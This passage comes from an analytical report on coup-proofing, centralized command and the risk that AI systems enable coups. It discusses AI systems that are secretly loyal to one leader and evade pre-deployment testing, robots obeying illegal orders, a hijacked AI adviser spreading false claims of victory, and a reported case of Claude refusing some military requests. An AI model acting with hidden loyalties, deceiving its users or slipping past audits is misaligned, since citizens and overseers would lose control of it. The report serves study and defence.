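Nobody has measured *q*, and a ruler could raise or lower it. He can choose relatives for the posts, pay them lavishly and watch them constantly. But a cousin who can command a palace guard may not be able to maintain a large software system. The people whose help would be enough for a coup might also include administrators and a supplier's engineers. Plotters who can choose among fifty such people will approach the two who look easiest to win over, and vetting the other forty-eight carefully won't stop them.

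### Where the model is too simple

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that officers decide independently, but they often share grievances. Suppose that half the time the army is content and each commander is recruitable with probability 0.8, and half the time, after a lost war or months without pay, every commander will join. The average is still 0.9, but the plot now survives about 55 percent of the time instead of 35. If the insiders at the node do not share the army's grievances, the ruler breaks even when each insider is recruitable with probability 0.74, which helps the case for central control.

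The insiders can also influence one another, which weakens the case. Two people who work in the same room may be friends, and if winning over one always wins over the other, the plotter in effect needs to recruit only one person. The break-even value then falls to 0.35.

The model also leaves out what happens after recruitment. Plotters who have recruited ten commanders still have to beat or outwait the rest of the army, and in the past about half of coup attempts failed. Plotters who hold a node that controls most of the force would presumably fail less often. If plots that get past recruitment succeed half the time under dispersed command and nine times in ten under central command, the break-even value for two insiders drops from 0.59 to 0.44. The nine in ten is a guess that assumes the force obeys the node, and it would be far too high for a force made up mostly of people.

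Another problem arises when the ruler falls ill or dies. Talmadge observed that in personalist regimes, where one person dominates both the army and the state, a rival may need only to arrest or kill the ruler and perhaps his immediate circle. A command system that took orders from the ruler alone would make this worse, since his death would leave the army without lawful instructions. He can avoid that by giving a deputy the same authority, but plotters can then recruit the deputy.

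Syria came close to such a crisis in late 1983, when President Hafez al-Asad was seriously ill. His brother Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, whose four brigades were the largest force in Damascus. Asad, suspecting that Rifaat meant to succeed him, brought the Special Forces and part of an armoured division into the city to reinforce the Republican Guard. The standoff lasted about a month in early 1984, until the brothers met in person and Rifaat accepted Asad's authority. Quinlivan treated it as evidence that rival forces can block a quick seizure of power. They could do so even while the ruler was weak because each had its own commander and weapons. If all the brigades had taken orders from one command system, the outcome might have depended on which brother's people were running it.

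Whoever guards the node also becomes powerful. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, the only security chief of Iraq's Baathist regime, attempted a coup that nearly succeeded despite poor organization and little political support. Quinlivan attributed its near success to Kzar's position, since no other service was watching him. The regime then created several security agencies with overlapping duties. A ruler with a single command system could not add a rival system in the same way without giving up some of the central control he wanted.

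Central control therefore makes plotting harder for a colonel with a regiment and easier for a general or official close to the centre. Using data from the Middle East and North Africa, Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that the best way to prevent a coup depends on whether elite officers or lower-ranking combat officers are behind it, because the two groups have different incentives and opportunities. Centralizing might keep a ruler safer for years if his past enemies were majors, but it could help enemies in his own cabinet.

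### The ruler's bargain and the country's

A ruler who centralizes command may make a successful coup less likely, but one that does succeed would give the plotters more complete control. This tradeoff can be rational for the ruler. If he is deposed he may lose his life, and it makes little difference to him whether his successor controls a tenth of the army or all of it, so he cares mainly about the probability of losing power.

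If careful vetting cuts the chance of recruiting each of two insiders to one in three, plotters recruit both one time in nine. If they still succeed nine times in ten once they have both, they overthrow the ruler 10 percent of the time. With dispersed command and ten commanders, the figure is about 17 percent, so the ruler should centralize.

The harm from a coup also depends on how much power the winners hold. A junta that controls a few battalions must bargain with the rest of the army, and often with judges, parties and civil servants too. These groups can extract promises, limit what the junta does, or remove it later. New rulers who controlled nearly all the force through one system would have much less need to bargain. In the example, dispersed command is better for the country if a takeover of the whole force would be more than about 1.7 times as bad as a takeover of part of it. A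 takeover of the whole force would easily meet that threshold because it would be much harder to reverse.

Leaders and their countries also have different stakes in a lost war. In 2014 Erica De Bruin defended the logic of Nouri al-Maliki's policy in Iraq, though not its results. As prime minister he had divided and politicized the security forces, which then fought badly against the Islamic State. Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes Article on Coup Prevention in Iraq* summarized her argument that a coup is much worse for an individual leader than a military defeat. The soldiers and the people in the towns they failed to hold suffered most from the defeat.

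For similar reasons, Forethought recommended that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. A ruler who fears a coup would probably resist this limit, and outsiders might struggle to impose it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examined six AI systems that governments from the United States to China use for surveillance, policing or choosing military targets. It found that centralized systems under executive direction, particularly in security and military institutions, often escape formal oversight. None of the six commands an army, but a legislature that cannot supervise a surveillance system may find a military command system just as hard to supervise.

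### What coup-proofed regimes did

History offers only an indirect test, because past rulers centralized command through people and telephones. Diem centralized it heavily, running a personal chain of command from the presidential palace to his corps and division commanders that bypassed the defence department and the General Staff. But he kept the airborne troops, marines and rangers under separate chains, so that he could call on one force if another rebelled. He survived a coup attempt in 1960 and the bombing of his palace by two of his own pilots in 1962. By October 1963, a new group of plotters had recruited Ton That Dinh, the general Diem trusted to hold the Saigon area. Their coup began on November 1, and soldiers killed Diem the next day.

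The Middle Eastern rulers whom Quinlivan studied combined control and division in much the same way. Asad usually telephoned instructions to his subordinates, and only three or four security chiefs could call him. He also kept several elite forces around Damascus under different commanders. Saddam let his field commanders decide very little for much of his rule, and kept the Republican Guard apart from the regular army. The Saudi royal family stationed its National Guard, which recruits from loyal tribes, between the capital and the regular army's bases on the borders.

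All these rulers concentrated the right to give orders while dividing the forces that would carry them out. Similarly, Sheena Greitens (2016), in *Dictators and Their Secret Police*, found that autocrats who mainly feared coups split their internal security services, while those who mainly feared popular revolt preferred unified ones. A single AI system that directed every unit would concentrate both command and force. The survival of Asad and Saddam is therefore weak evidence that such a system would protect a ruler, since both kept their forces divided.

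Their survival is still impressive. By Quinlivan's count, Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Asad then held power until he died in 2000, and Saddam ruled until the American invasion in 2003. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, found that sophisticated measures kept rulers in office longer and ended the rapid series of coups in some countries. But the general risk of a coup remained high, even for rulers who lasted a long time.

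Statistical studies do not settle the matter either. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-Proofing and Civil War*, reviewed the research and described the results as mixed. The studies she discussed mostly measured purges, paramilitary forces and the number of rival armies, so they provide little evidence about central command. Their results are also hard to interpret because rulers adopt these measures when they expect a coup. A useful measure can therefore look useless, since it is used where the risk is already higher.

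North Vietnam complicates the ruler's case further. Its officers had considerable authority on the battlefield, its units communicated freely with one another, and Talmadge found no history of coups or attempts. The Communist Party had built the army, and many senior leaders held posts in both. *The Origins of Military Supremacy in Dictatorships*, by Dan Slater and his co-authors, argued that armies created from scratch by authoritarian mass parties have generally stayed obedient, while armies with separate origins have often had the independence to dominate. If that is right, central control is partly a substitute for loyalty that a regime failed to build earlier, and a ruler who has that loyalty can safely let his officers use their own judgment.

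### The military price

Coup-proofing usually makes an army worse at fighting. In South Vietnam, commanders often received orders from several military and civilian authorities at once, and officers remained passive long after President Diem's death. Training also suffered. In the first half of 1969, 66 percent of the army's manoeuvre battalions did no training, and only 4 percent did a month or more.

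Syria was weakened in a different way in its 1973 war with Israel. It had recently received several hundred modern T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union, but gave them to the Republican Guard and two armoured divisions in the rear. The infantry divisions that made the surprise assault used older equipment. The best tanks entered the battle later, after Syria had lost the advantage of surprise. Egypt, which received the same tanks at about the same time, put them in the brigades that led its attack across the Suez Canal.

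These examples mix the effects of central command with those of favouritism, poor training and rival armies, and the statistics have the same weakness. According to Sudduth, Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt studied battles between 1965 and 1999 and found that the more an attacker had coup-proofed its army relative to the defender, the more attackers died for each defender killed. This is good evidence that coup-proofing measures together make an army fight worse, but not of how much centralization contributes.

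Scholars also disagree about whether rulers who fear coups want skilled officers. Quinlivan thought that such rulers encouraged technical expertise, because a trained officer can calculate how much force a coup would need and may be deterred by the answer. Talmadge found that they often remove officers who prove too capable. One observer in South Vietnam wrote in 1970 that higher rank often went with less military skill. Talmadge's account fits the Vietnamese evidence better, though a ruler who wanted good technicians and poor leaders could follow both practices in one army.

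Coup-proofing can also help rebels. Rulers often keep their best troops in guard units near the capital. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, argued that rebellion becomes more likely when rulers hesitate to send those units away. They hesitate most when the risk of a coup is high.

Rulers can reverse some of the damage if they come to fear a foreign enemy more than their own officers. Iraq had organized its army mainly to prevent coups when it invaded Iran in 1980, and Bharadvaj and Woods wrote in War on the Rocks that it found itself unable to win. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) used newly declassified records to show that the army performed better after Saddam changed how it promoted officers, trained, commanded and shared information later in the war. The Republican Guard grew from one brigade at the start of the war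 to twenty-eight, and took in competent officers from outside Saddam's home region. South Vietnam made a similar exception for its 1st Division, which faced the North's regular troops and was too far from Saigon to be much use in a coup. Its commander chose subordinates on merit and trained them realistically.

AI could reduce the harm that central command does to an army's performance in war. Central command has served armies badly largely because a distant headquarters learns about events late, often from officers who are afraid to report bad news, and then takes too long to decide. Software that received data directly from vehicles and sensors could shorten the delay and make it harder for officers to report false victories. It would not help units that lost their connection, and the ruler would depend on the few people able to tell him whether the information was accurate. But rulers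 have most often handed authority back to their officers because they feared losing a war, as Saddam did during the war with Iran, and they would no longer have that reason if a centrally directed army could fight well.

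## The view that captured stations coordinate people and do not command them

In *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of past coups, Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who taught at the US Air War College, argued that plotters want the radio station because soldiers listen to it and know that other soldiers are listening too. The broadcast changes what officers expect of one another without having to order anyone to do anything, and in Singh's account those expectations decide most coups. This differs from the report's description so far of a captured node as a way for a plotter or ruler to move units.

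### Why officers follow the side they expect to win

Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, described two older accounts of coups that Singh rejected. In the first, a coup is a battle that the stronger or quicker side wins. But both sides come from the same state and want a country left to govern, so they hold back, and the losers usually surrender or flee. In the second, a coup is an election among officers that the more popular side wins. Ghanaian officers who had lived through coups told Singh that their politics had little to do with which side they chose. They wanted to protect themselves and their soldiers, so they joined whoever was likely to win.

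Singh compared officers' position in a coup to a textbook coordination game called the battle of the sexes, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. In the game, a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments, and each would rather give way than go out alone. Officers would likewise rather all be on the side they like less than fight one another, so they can all end up backing the ruler or all backing the plotters. This is how a hated ruler can survive for years, according to *Power Lies Trembling*, an online essay on Singh's book and two others. Each person expects the others not to move against him, so nobody does.

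Plotters therefore try to persuade officers that the coup has already succeeded. Singh calls this "making a fact": the plotters announce that they have won, and officers make it true by acting as though it were. He thinks a speech about the government's crimes wastes airtime that the plotters could use to claim the army's support.

The announcement has to be public. Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* reprints an interview about Juan Guaidó's attempt to win over the Venezuelan military, in which Singh explained that a commander who reads a tweet can't tell how many other officers have seen it. Most would avoid following an opposition leader's account because military intelligence might notice. With a broadcast, each officer knows that the others heard the same words at the same moment. Game theorists call this common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows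 that everyone else knows it, and so on.

### An officer's choice in numbers

Suppose an officer gains 1 if he is on the winning side and loses 3 if he is on the losing side. Because he values loyalty, he also gains 2 if he stands by the ruler, whoever wins. Let *p* be his estimate of the coup's chance of success.

- If he joins the coup, he can expect *p* − 3(1 − *p*), which equals 4*p* − 3.
- If he stays loyal, he can expect (1 − *p*) − 3*p* + 2, which equals 3 − 4*p*.

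Joining is better only if *p* exceeds 0.75. An officer who didn't care who ruled would join at anything above 0.5.

Loyalty matters less as the stakes rise. If a gain is worth *g*, a loss costs *l* and loyalty is worth *v*, the officer joins when *p* exceeds 1/2 + *v*/(2(*g* + *l*)). If the loss rises from 3 to 7, perhaps because the winners shoot their opponents, the same loyal officer joins when *p* exceeds 0.625. This may be why Singh's officers could act against their own politics. But at the original stakes, no broadcast can persuade an officer who values loyalty at 4 or more to join.

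Suppose a hundred officers have the same threshold of 0.75, each commands a battalion, and the coup's chance of success equals the share who join. If each expects a tenth of the others to join, they all stay loyal and the coup fails. The plotters then claim that most of the army is with them. One officer knows this is a lie, but he thinks eight in ten of his colleagues would believe it and join.

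If the plotters send the claim privately, and he guesses that three in ten colleagues have received it, he expects 24 percent of his colleagues to join, so he stays loyal. If they broadcast it and everyone hears, he expects 80 percent to join, so he joins too, even though he doesn't believe the claim. The broadcast moves every officer's estimate past the threshold at once, so the other sceptics also join and the plotters get the whole army.

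The result is fragile. If a tenth of the officers miss the broadcast, the expected share falls to 72 percent and the sceptics stay loyal.

### Singh's evidence

Singh assembled 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants, according to the bookseller BookCurl's description of *Seizing Power*. Powell and Thyne counted slightly fewer attempts over a period ten years longer, so these totals depend heavily on how a researcher defines an attempt. *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016) quotes Singh's definition, which requires some members of the military, police or security forces to take part. It uses the same one-week test of success as Powell and Thyne's but also requires the new government to be substantively different. By Singh's count, at least one attempt took place in 80 percent of countries in sub-Saharan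 Africa, 76 percent in North Africa and the Middle East, 67 percent in Latin America and half in Asia.

The most important pattern in the data is that coups led by senior generals succeeded more often than those led by middle-ranking officers, and those led by the lowest ranks succeeded least often. Singh attributes this to generals' ability to control what other officers hear. Generals can call meetings and use their connections, while a captain has to seize a radio station to reach the same people.

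In a review also titled *Seizing Power*, Sutton (2016) found the book's statistics less convincing than its case studies. The statistics rest on two correlations, one with the plotters' rank and one with the results of earlier coups, and generals may also win because they control more troops. In *When Coups Win*, Capozza argued that plotters choose when to act, so their success rate reflects how much risk they will accept more than how strong the regime is. If desperate sergeants strike at worse odds than comfortable generals, the sergeants will fail more often even if they communicate just as well. But Capozza also reported that success is highest for the actors with the least firepower, which counts against the idea that generals win because they control more troops. The link between rank and success is consistent with Singh's theory but does not prove it.

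Most of his detailed evidence came from Ghana, where he examined seven episodes from 1967 to 1981. The contents list on BookCurl shows that he sorted them by rank, with two from the top of the military, two from the middle and three from the bottom.

In 1978 nearly all of Ghana's senior commanders wanted to remove the head of state, General Ignatius Acheampong. They couldn't confirm this with one another, because a meeting without him would have looked like a plot. Then Acheampong sent one general a letter criticizing the command structure. The general used it as a pretext to call a series of meetings, which ended with a bloodless coup in Acheampong's office. The plotters didn't need a broadcasting station, because a meeting, like a broadcast, lets people know what everyone else has heard.

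Jerry Rawlings, a junior air force officer, later took power with fewer than a dozen armed men. The government helped him by broadcasting warnings about him and pleas not to cooperate, which made him sound stronger than he was. A soldier who heard those appeals did not know how many others were with Rawlings, so standing aside was the safest choice.

The Soviet coup of August 1991 had the opposite balance of forces. The plotters included almost all the senior members of the government, and they struck while President Mikhail Gorbachev was on holiday. But they allowed Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, to reach the Russian parliament, where he made speeches while his allies spread stories that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. According to Orbach, the plotters became almost certain that their troops would not obey them. They cancelled the attack on the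 parliament at the last moment, and the coup soon collapsed.

This is the most useful of Singh's cases for judging command nodes. The plotters held the top of the command structure but lost because they stopped believing it would work for them. But they never gave the final order, so nobody knows whether the troops would have carried it out.

Singh's choice of cases weakens his evidence. Orbach objected that seven of the eight cases come from one country, and that starting the data in 1950 leaves out the many European, Chinese and Japanese coups from earlier decades. The Strategy Bridge added that one of the seven, from 1975, was Acheampong purging his own officers, which scholars don't generally count as a coup.

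### Plotters who held the station and lost

The Turkish plotters of July 2016 failed even though they did much of what should make a coup succeed under Singh's theory. They seized the state broadcaster TRT, the private channel CNN Türk and the newspaper *Hürriyet*, and they broadcast a statement to the nation. But President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on television through an aide's iPhone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties all condemned the coup.

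Singh thought the Turkish plotters had handled the broadcasts badly. He told On the Media, an American public radio programme, that they had left CNN Türk running long enough for Erdoğan to appear on it, and shut it down only afterwards. They had also made a newscaster read an anonymous statement. When a general shows his own face on screen, he risks his life, so viewers infer that he expects to win. They could not infer this from a captive newsreader. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos sent the same kind of signal against a coup by appearing on television in military uniform. Singh credits that broadcast with defeating the coup.

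These explanations are plausible, but a theory that attributes every failure to a poor broadcast is hard to test. A similar complaint appeared in The Strategy Bridge about the 1967 coup attempt in Ghana, in which the plotters controlled the messages and confused senior officers until loyal middle-ranking officers arrested the plotters. Singh counted this as a near success for messaging, but it could equally show that loyalty defeated messaging. To test the theory fairly, researchers could rate the broadcasts without knowing how each coup ended, then check whether coups with better broadcasts succeeded more often.

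Loyalty also mattered more in older coups than Singh's Ghanaian interviews suggest. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers killed several leaders and occupied much of the city centre, and some undecided officers began to think the rebels would win. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to suppress them and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard himself. Even officers who sympathized with the rebels could not defy a ruler they considered divine, and the rising was over within days. In Berlin in July 1944, plotters assured their colleagues that the whole army had joined them, but they failed to take the radio stations. Joseph Goebbels announced by radio that Hitler was alive, and even the plotters' supporters began to desert.

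Expectations mattered in both cases, but so did beliefs the officers had held for years. In the game above, Japanese officers valued loyalty to the emperor at more than 4, and each knew that the others did too. Even with a perfect broadcast, plotters could have won over very few people.

Luttwak (2016), in the revised edition of his 1968 handbook *Coup d'État*, wrote that plotters could no longer gain much by seizing "the radio station". Even very small countries may have a dozen broadcasters, and social media has made all broadcasting less important. Luttwak's handbook is the best-known version of the battle account, yet he too described guns in a coup as "an aid to persuasion" and observed that coups rarely succeed if the plotters use them much. He and Singh disagree more about how much one station can still help plotters persuade people than about the role of persuasion itself.

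The loss of a single station does not necessarily help the ruler, because he also finds it harder to reach everyone at once. Orbach expects future plotters and governments to compete over news that neither can silence, as both sides did in Moscow in 1991. *Power Lies Trembling* offered a prediction that would help test Singh's theory, which is that radio should remain important in coups in developing countries even where most people get their news elsewhere, because a country has few radio channels and everyone knows what they are.

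### Free media as insurance for a ruler

Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin, in *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup*, modelled how media outside a plotter's control can help a ruler. They focused mainly on citizens, whom Singh considered largely irrelevant unless they could influence officers. They listed coups that mass protests helped to reverse, including those in France in 1961, Venezuela in 2002 and Turkey in 2016. But when Leonid Brezhnev and his allies removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, the Soviet public learned of it only after the new leaders had replaced the palace guards.

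In the model, citizens don't know whether their ruler is good or bad. He decides in advance how free the media will be, and free media report the truth about him. An officer then decides whether to attempt a coup. Citizens may then protest, either to bring the ruler back after a coup or to remove him if there wasn't one. Protesting is a burden, so they do it only if they feel strongly enough about the result.

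A ruler who fears only protest should censor everything, since doubt keeps people at home. But if the ruler also fears a coup, he or she may prefer free media, because the new government benefits if people stay at home after a coup.

In one numerical example of the model, citizens think there is a 40 percent chance that the ruler is bad. With no free media, the officer attempts a coup, and protesters restore the ruler only 10 percent of the time. With fully free media, there is a 60 percent chance that the public learns the ruler is good, in which case the officer expects a large counter-protest and does not attempt a coup. The ruler's chance of survival rises from 10 to 60 percent. If citizens thought there was only a 20 percent chance that he was bad, the officer would not risk a coup even without free media, and the ruler would do better to keep the media silent.

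The model doesn't include how citizens stop armed units, and its numbers are illustrative. But it shows why a ruler might not want a monopoly over what people hear. If he silences every other channel, plotters who capture his can be the only ones people hear.

### What a radio station and an AI command node have in common

If Singh is right, the history of plotters seizing radio stations provides almost no evidence about what would happen if someone captured an AI system that commands drones, though people who worry about such systems often cite it. Officers who hear a broadcast still decide for themselves what to do, based on who seems to be winning and what they expect other officers to do, whereas a drone that carries out any correctly coded order would obey regardless of who was winning or what other drones would do.

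Comparing a command node to a captured station could understate or overstate the node's value to a plotter. A node that machines obey could be more useful than a station, because he would not have to persuade anyone and rumours could not demoralize his forces, as they did the plotters in Moscow. But the node would give him only the machines connected to it. A convincing broadcast can win over units that have no link to the plotters, and each unit that joins makes the next more likely to follow.

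The analogy works much better for AI that advises people. Forethought described a future military that hasn't fully automated its forces but relies heavily on AI for strategic advice. Several companies supply AI advisers, but most personnel use the best one. During a crisis with a foreign adversary, some senior officials decide that the civilian government will ruin the country's security. They include the few officers with access to the most advanced hacking tools, which they use to take over the adviser. It tells all its users at the same time that the coup has broad support in the military and has already succeeded. The plotters occupy the main government buildings and meet no serious opposition from the armed forces.

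A hijacked adviser plays the same role as Singh's broadcast and requires no automated weapons. Plotters need far less to hijack it than to hack and control a whole fleet of machines. It might also be more convincing than a captured station, because listeners can guess that there are soldiers in the studio, but a hijacked adviser looks the same as before.

However, Singh's objection to Twitter applies here too. An adviser speaks to each officer privately, so no officer can see what it has told the others. Its message becomes common knowledge only if officers know that nearly all their colleagues use the same system and receive the same answer. The scenario therefore depends on one supplier being dominant. If the army used three unrelated advisers and one reported that the coup had won, an officer could consult the other two and would know that his colleagues could too. A shared digital map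 may be closer to a broadcast than an adviser is, because commanders already know that other headquarters are looking at it. If it showed twenty battalions going over to the plotters, each commander would assume the others had seen it too.

Unlike a general on television, an AI adviser also has nothing to lose if its claim is false, so the claim is only as credible as the adviser's reputation. Suppose an officer gives the coup a 30 percent chance of success before he consults a system that is right 95 percent of the time. If he is sure nobody has tampered with it, its report of victory raises his estimate to 89 percent. If he thinks there is a 10 percent chance that plotters have hijacked it and made it report victory regardless, his estimate rises to only 74 percent, just below the 75 percent he needs to join.

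So a little suspicion could defeat the plan. But an officer who distrusts the adviser will still join if he thinks his colleagues believe it, for the same reason as the sceptic who heard the radio. Officers would need to know that their colleagues distrust the adviser too. An army could help by training officers together for the possibility that the adviser is compromised, and by giving them another way to check with one another.

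### When people choose sides among machines

A partly automated force would combine machines that obey the node with officers who watch to see who is winning. Assume again that the coup's chance of success equals the share of the force behind it, that machines count equally with human units, and that each officer joins if he puts that chance above 0.75. Let *a* be the machines' share of the force. If the plotters control all the machines, an officer joins when he expects more than (0.75 − *a*)/(1 − *a*) of his colleagues to join. If the ruler controls them, the threshold is 0.75/(1 − *a*). The table shows these thresholds.

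| Automated share of the force | Plotters control the machines | Ruler controls the machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 72% | 83% |
| 25% | 67% | He never joins |
| 50% | 50% | He never joins |
| 70% | 17% | He never joins |

If machines make up more than 75 percent of the force, plotters who control them no longer need to persuade anyone. Below that share, the machines help the plotters, but the outcome still depends on what the officers expect of one another. The table also supports the ruler's case for central control. If machines make up a quarter of the force and everyone knows the ruler controls them, a coup among the officers has no chance of gathering support. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because drones are much worse than a battalion at holding a ministry.

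Uncertainty about who controls the machines can deter officers from joining a coup. If half the force is automated and an officer thinks there is an even chance that the plotters control that half, he won't join even if he expects all his colleagues to. Plotters who have secretly hijacked a command system would therefore have to prove it in public before it won anyone over. They might fly the drones over the capital, or have a general announce on television what the drones will do next. Either would also alert the government that it had lost control of the system, and engineers could start trying to regain it.

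Automation might also remove a reason for restraint. Officers told Singh that they avoided fighting because they did not want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause or fire on fellow soldiers. A commander whose force consists of drones has no soldiers to lose. If both sides have such forces, they may be quicker to fight, and the coup may look more like a battle, which Singh thought coups usually were not. This is untested in any coup so far, and some commanders might still hold back to avoid killing people on the other side.

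## The view that the main danger is people who already have access

Some writers on AI and coups worry less about people who storm or hack a command node than about those who already use it. Their reason is that plotters who hijack a command system have to convince officers that they control it, while a president who gives orders through the same system doesn't, because everyone already expects the army's machines to obey him.

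In the Forethought report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects (the companies or state programmes that build the most advanced systems) as the people most likely to stage a coup with AI. A head of state has the legal authority to command but usually can't operate the software. The officers and technicians who run it know how to send an order, but their superiors can dismiss them and cancel their codes. A supplier's engineers may understand the system better than anyone in the military, and may still be updating it, but no soldier has a duty to obey them.

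Coups come from inside the state by definition, so the historical record can't show that insiders are more dangerous than outsiders. Singh found that generals' coups succeeded more often than those of lower ranks, which suggests that rank helps. But the generals still needed other people to go along with them. Davidson and his colleagues think advanced AI could remove that need, because AI systems could be loyal to one person, openly or in secret.

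### Singular loyalty

Forethought illustrated singular loyalty with a military example. As tension with a rival power grows, officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him, and the military is under great pressure to deploy them quickly. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will in some circumstances carry out even illegal orders from him that could enable a coup.

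A coup could happen even if nobody was planning one when the developers trained the robots. Almost every order a head of state gives is lawful, so years of exercises might not reveal whether the robots would follow the law or the head of state when the two conflict. This would matter if a president ordered the robots to keep legislators out of their building just before a vote to remove him. Their response would depend on details of their training that nobody had chosen with such an order in mind. If they had practised obeying the president thousands of times and refusing him hardly ever, they would probably obey.

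Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't expect AI systems to be completely loyal to leaders by default. They think military systems will face considerable scrutiny and pressure to follow the law and ethical norms. They still worry because leaders who want obedient systems already have the authority to push for them, and may succeed by bending a few norms. Correct behaviour is also hard to specify, so a system that simply obeys is easier to build.

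The same thing could happen outside the army. In another of their scenarios, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put his directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts let him proceed. Those systems could help him watch his opponents and keep the government running if civil servants went on strike, though they could not seize a parliament building. Such strikes have been one way for the public to resist a self-coup.

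These arguments are about future systems, and Forethought says the risk depends on AI far more capable than today's. But a government could close the gap in the military scenario by deciding, before it buys the robots, which instruction takes precedence.

### Secret loyalty and the limits of testing

Government officials or a foreign power could try to build a secret loyalty into an AI system, but Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk. In its main scenario, a chief executive has replaced most of his staff with obedient AI systems, so the human engineers who might have noticed his plan or told a journalist no longer work there. He tells the AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation builds the same loyalty into its successors. Eventually the company's technology controls the army's robots.

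An army would presumably test such robots before buying them, but a secretly loyal robot could pass the tests and act only after deployment. Suppose the hidden behaviour appears in one in every 10,000 situations the robot could face, and the army tests it in 1,000 situations picked at random. The army would miss the behaviour about 90 percent of the time. With 10,000 tests, it would still miss it 37 percent of the time. It would need about 46,000 tests to cut that to 1 percent. If the robot acts only on a private signal, or can tell an exercise from a real crisis, even an unlimited number of tests could miss the behaviour.

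Testing at the point of purchase may also miss the loyalty. It could have come from an earlier model or training data that the army never sees, or arrive later in an update. And if the developer is far ahead of the government in AI, the inspectors may not know what to look for.

Laboratory work from 2025 and 2026 supports part of this argument by showing that language models can have hidden objectives and that inspection can find them. Researchers trained models to pursue hidden objectives, then asked people who didn't know the objectives to find them. These auditors often succeeded, especially when they could examine the training data and the model's internal workings. They had more trouble when they could only talk to the model, and some training methods hid the objective much better than others. But these were small experiments on models built for the purpose, and a company leader who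 wanted to rule a country would try harder to hide an objective than researchers who wanted the science to succeed.

In Forethought's scenario, the executive also succeeds only if nobody left in the company can object, the AI systems' loyalty to him survives each new generation, and the army puts enough of its force under their control for the coup to succeed. An outside audit at any stage could expose him. Davidson and his colleagues therefore recommend that auditors examine the models, data and training code while developers are still building the system, and that developers secure their systems against their own senior executives.

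### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a US court had to decide how far a military should trust an AI supplier, in a case about open restrictions rather than hidden ones. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026.

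The Pentagon argued that commanders couldn't be sure Claude would do a lawful task when they needed it. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative commentary on the case, acknowledged that officials didn't claim Anthropic had secretly compromised the model. It reported that the court record described Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. An officer who had relied on Claude for such work would have had reason to worry.

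Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved, and that AI could make surveillance of the public far more intrusive. It also said the government was punishing it for its opinions. Its reported arguments were not about coups, but weapons that need no soldiers and a means of watching the whole population would be very useful to a president attempting a self-coup, so the two limits would have provided some protection against one.

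One difficulty with both limits is that somebody has to decide what they cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, pointed out that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition. A contract that bans them therefore gives considerable power to whoever interprets the term.

The courts split, partly because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the Pentagon under a law that defines such a risk mainly as sabotage by an adversary. She found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model", according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, an American news report copied by the Argentine website Formosa Deportiva. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington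 upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic's motives didn't matter in that case because the law covers any person able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep Claude from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary and authorized. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quoted him and reported that the majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a risk of this kind. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

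Henderson's distinction matters for coups because a restriction that a supplier announces in a contract is close to the opposite of a secret loyalty. The buyer can read it, bargain over it or go elsewhere. If governments punish suppliers as severely for open restrictions as for hidden ones, suppliers have less reason to be open about them. But a commander whose software won't work in a crisis has the same problem whether or not the supplier warned him.

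### What the June memorandum requires

President Donald Trump had set a general policy on such disputes on June 5, 2026, before either ruling. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster while "safeguarding the constitutional chain of command". He said public trust in the military rests on a chain of accountability that runs from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the troops. This is the best argument for the government's position, because voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs an AI company.

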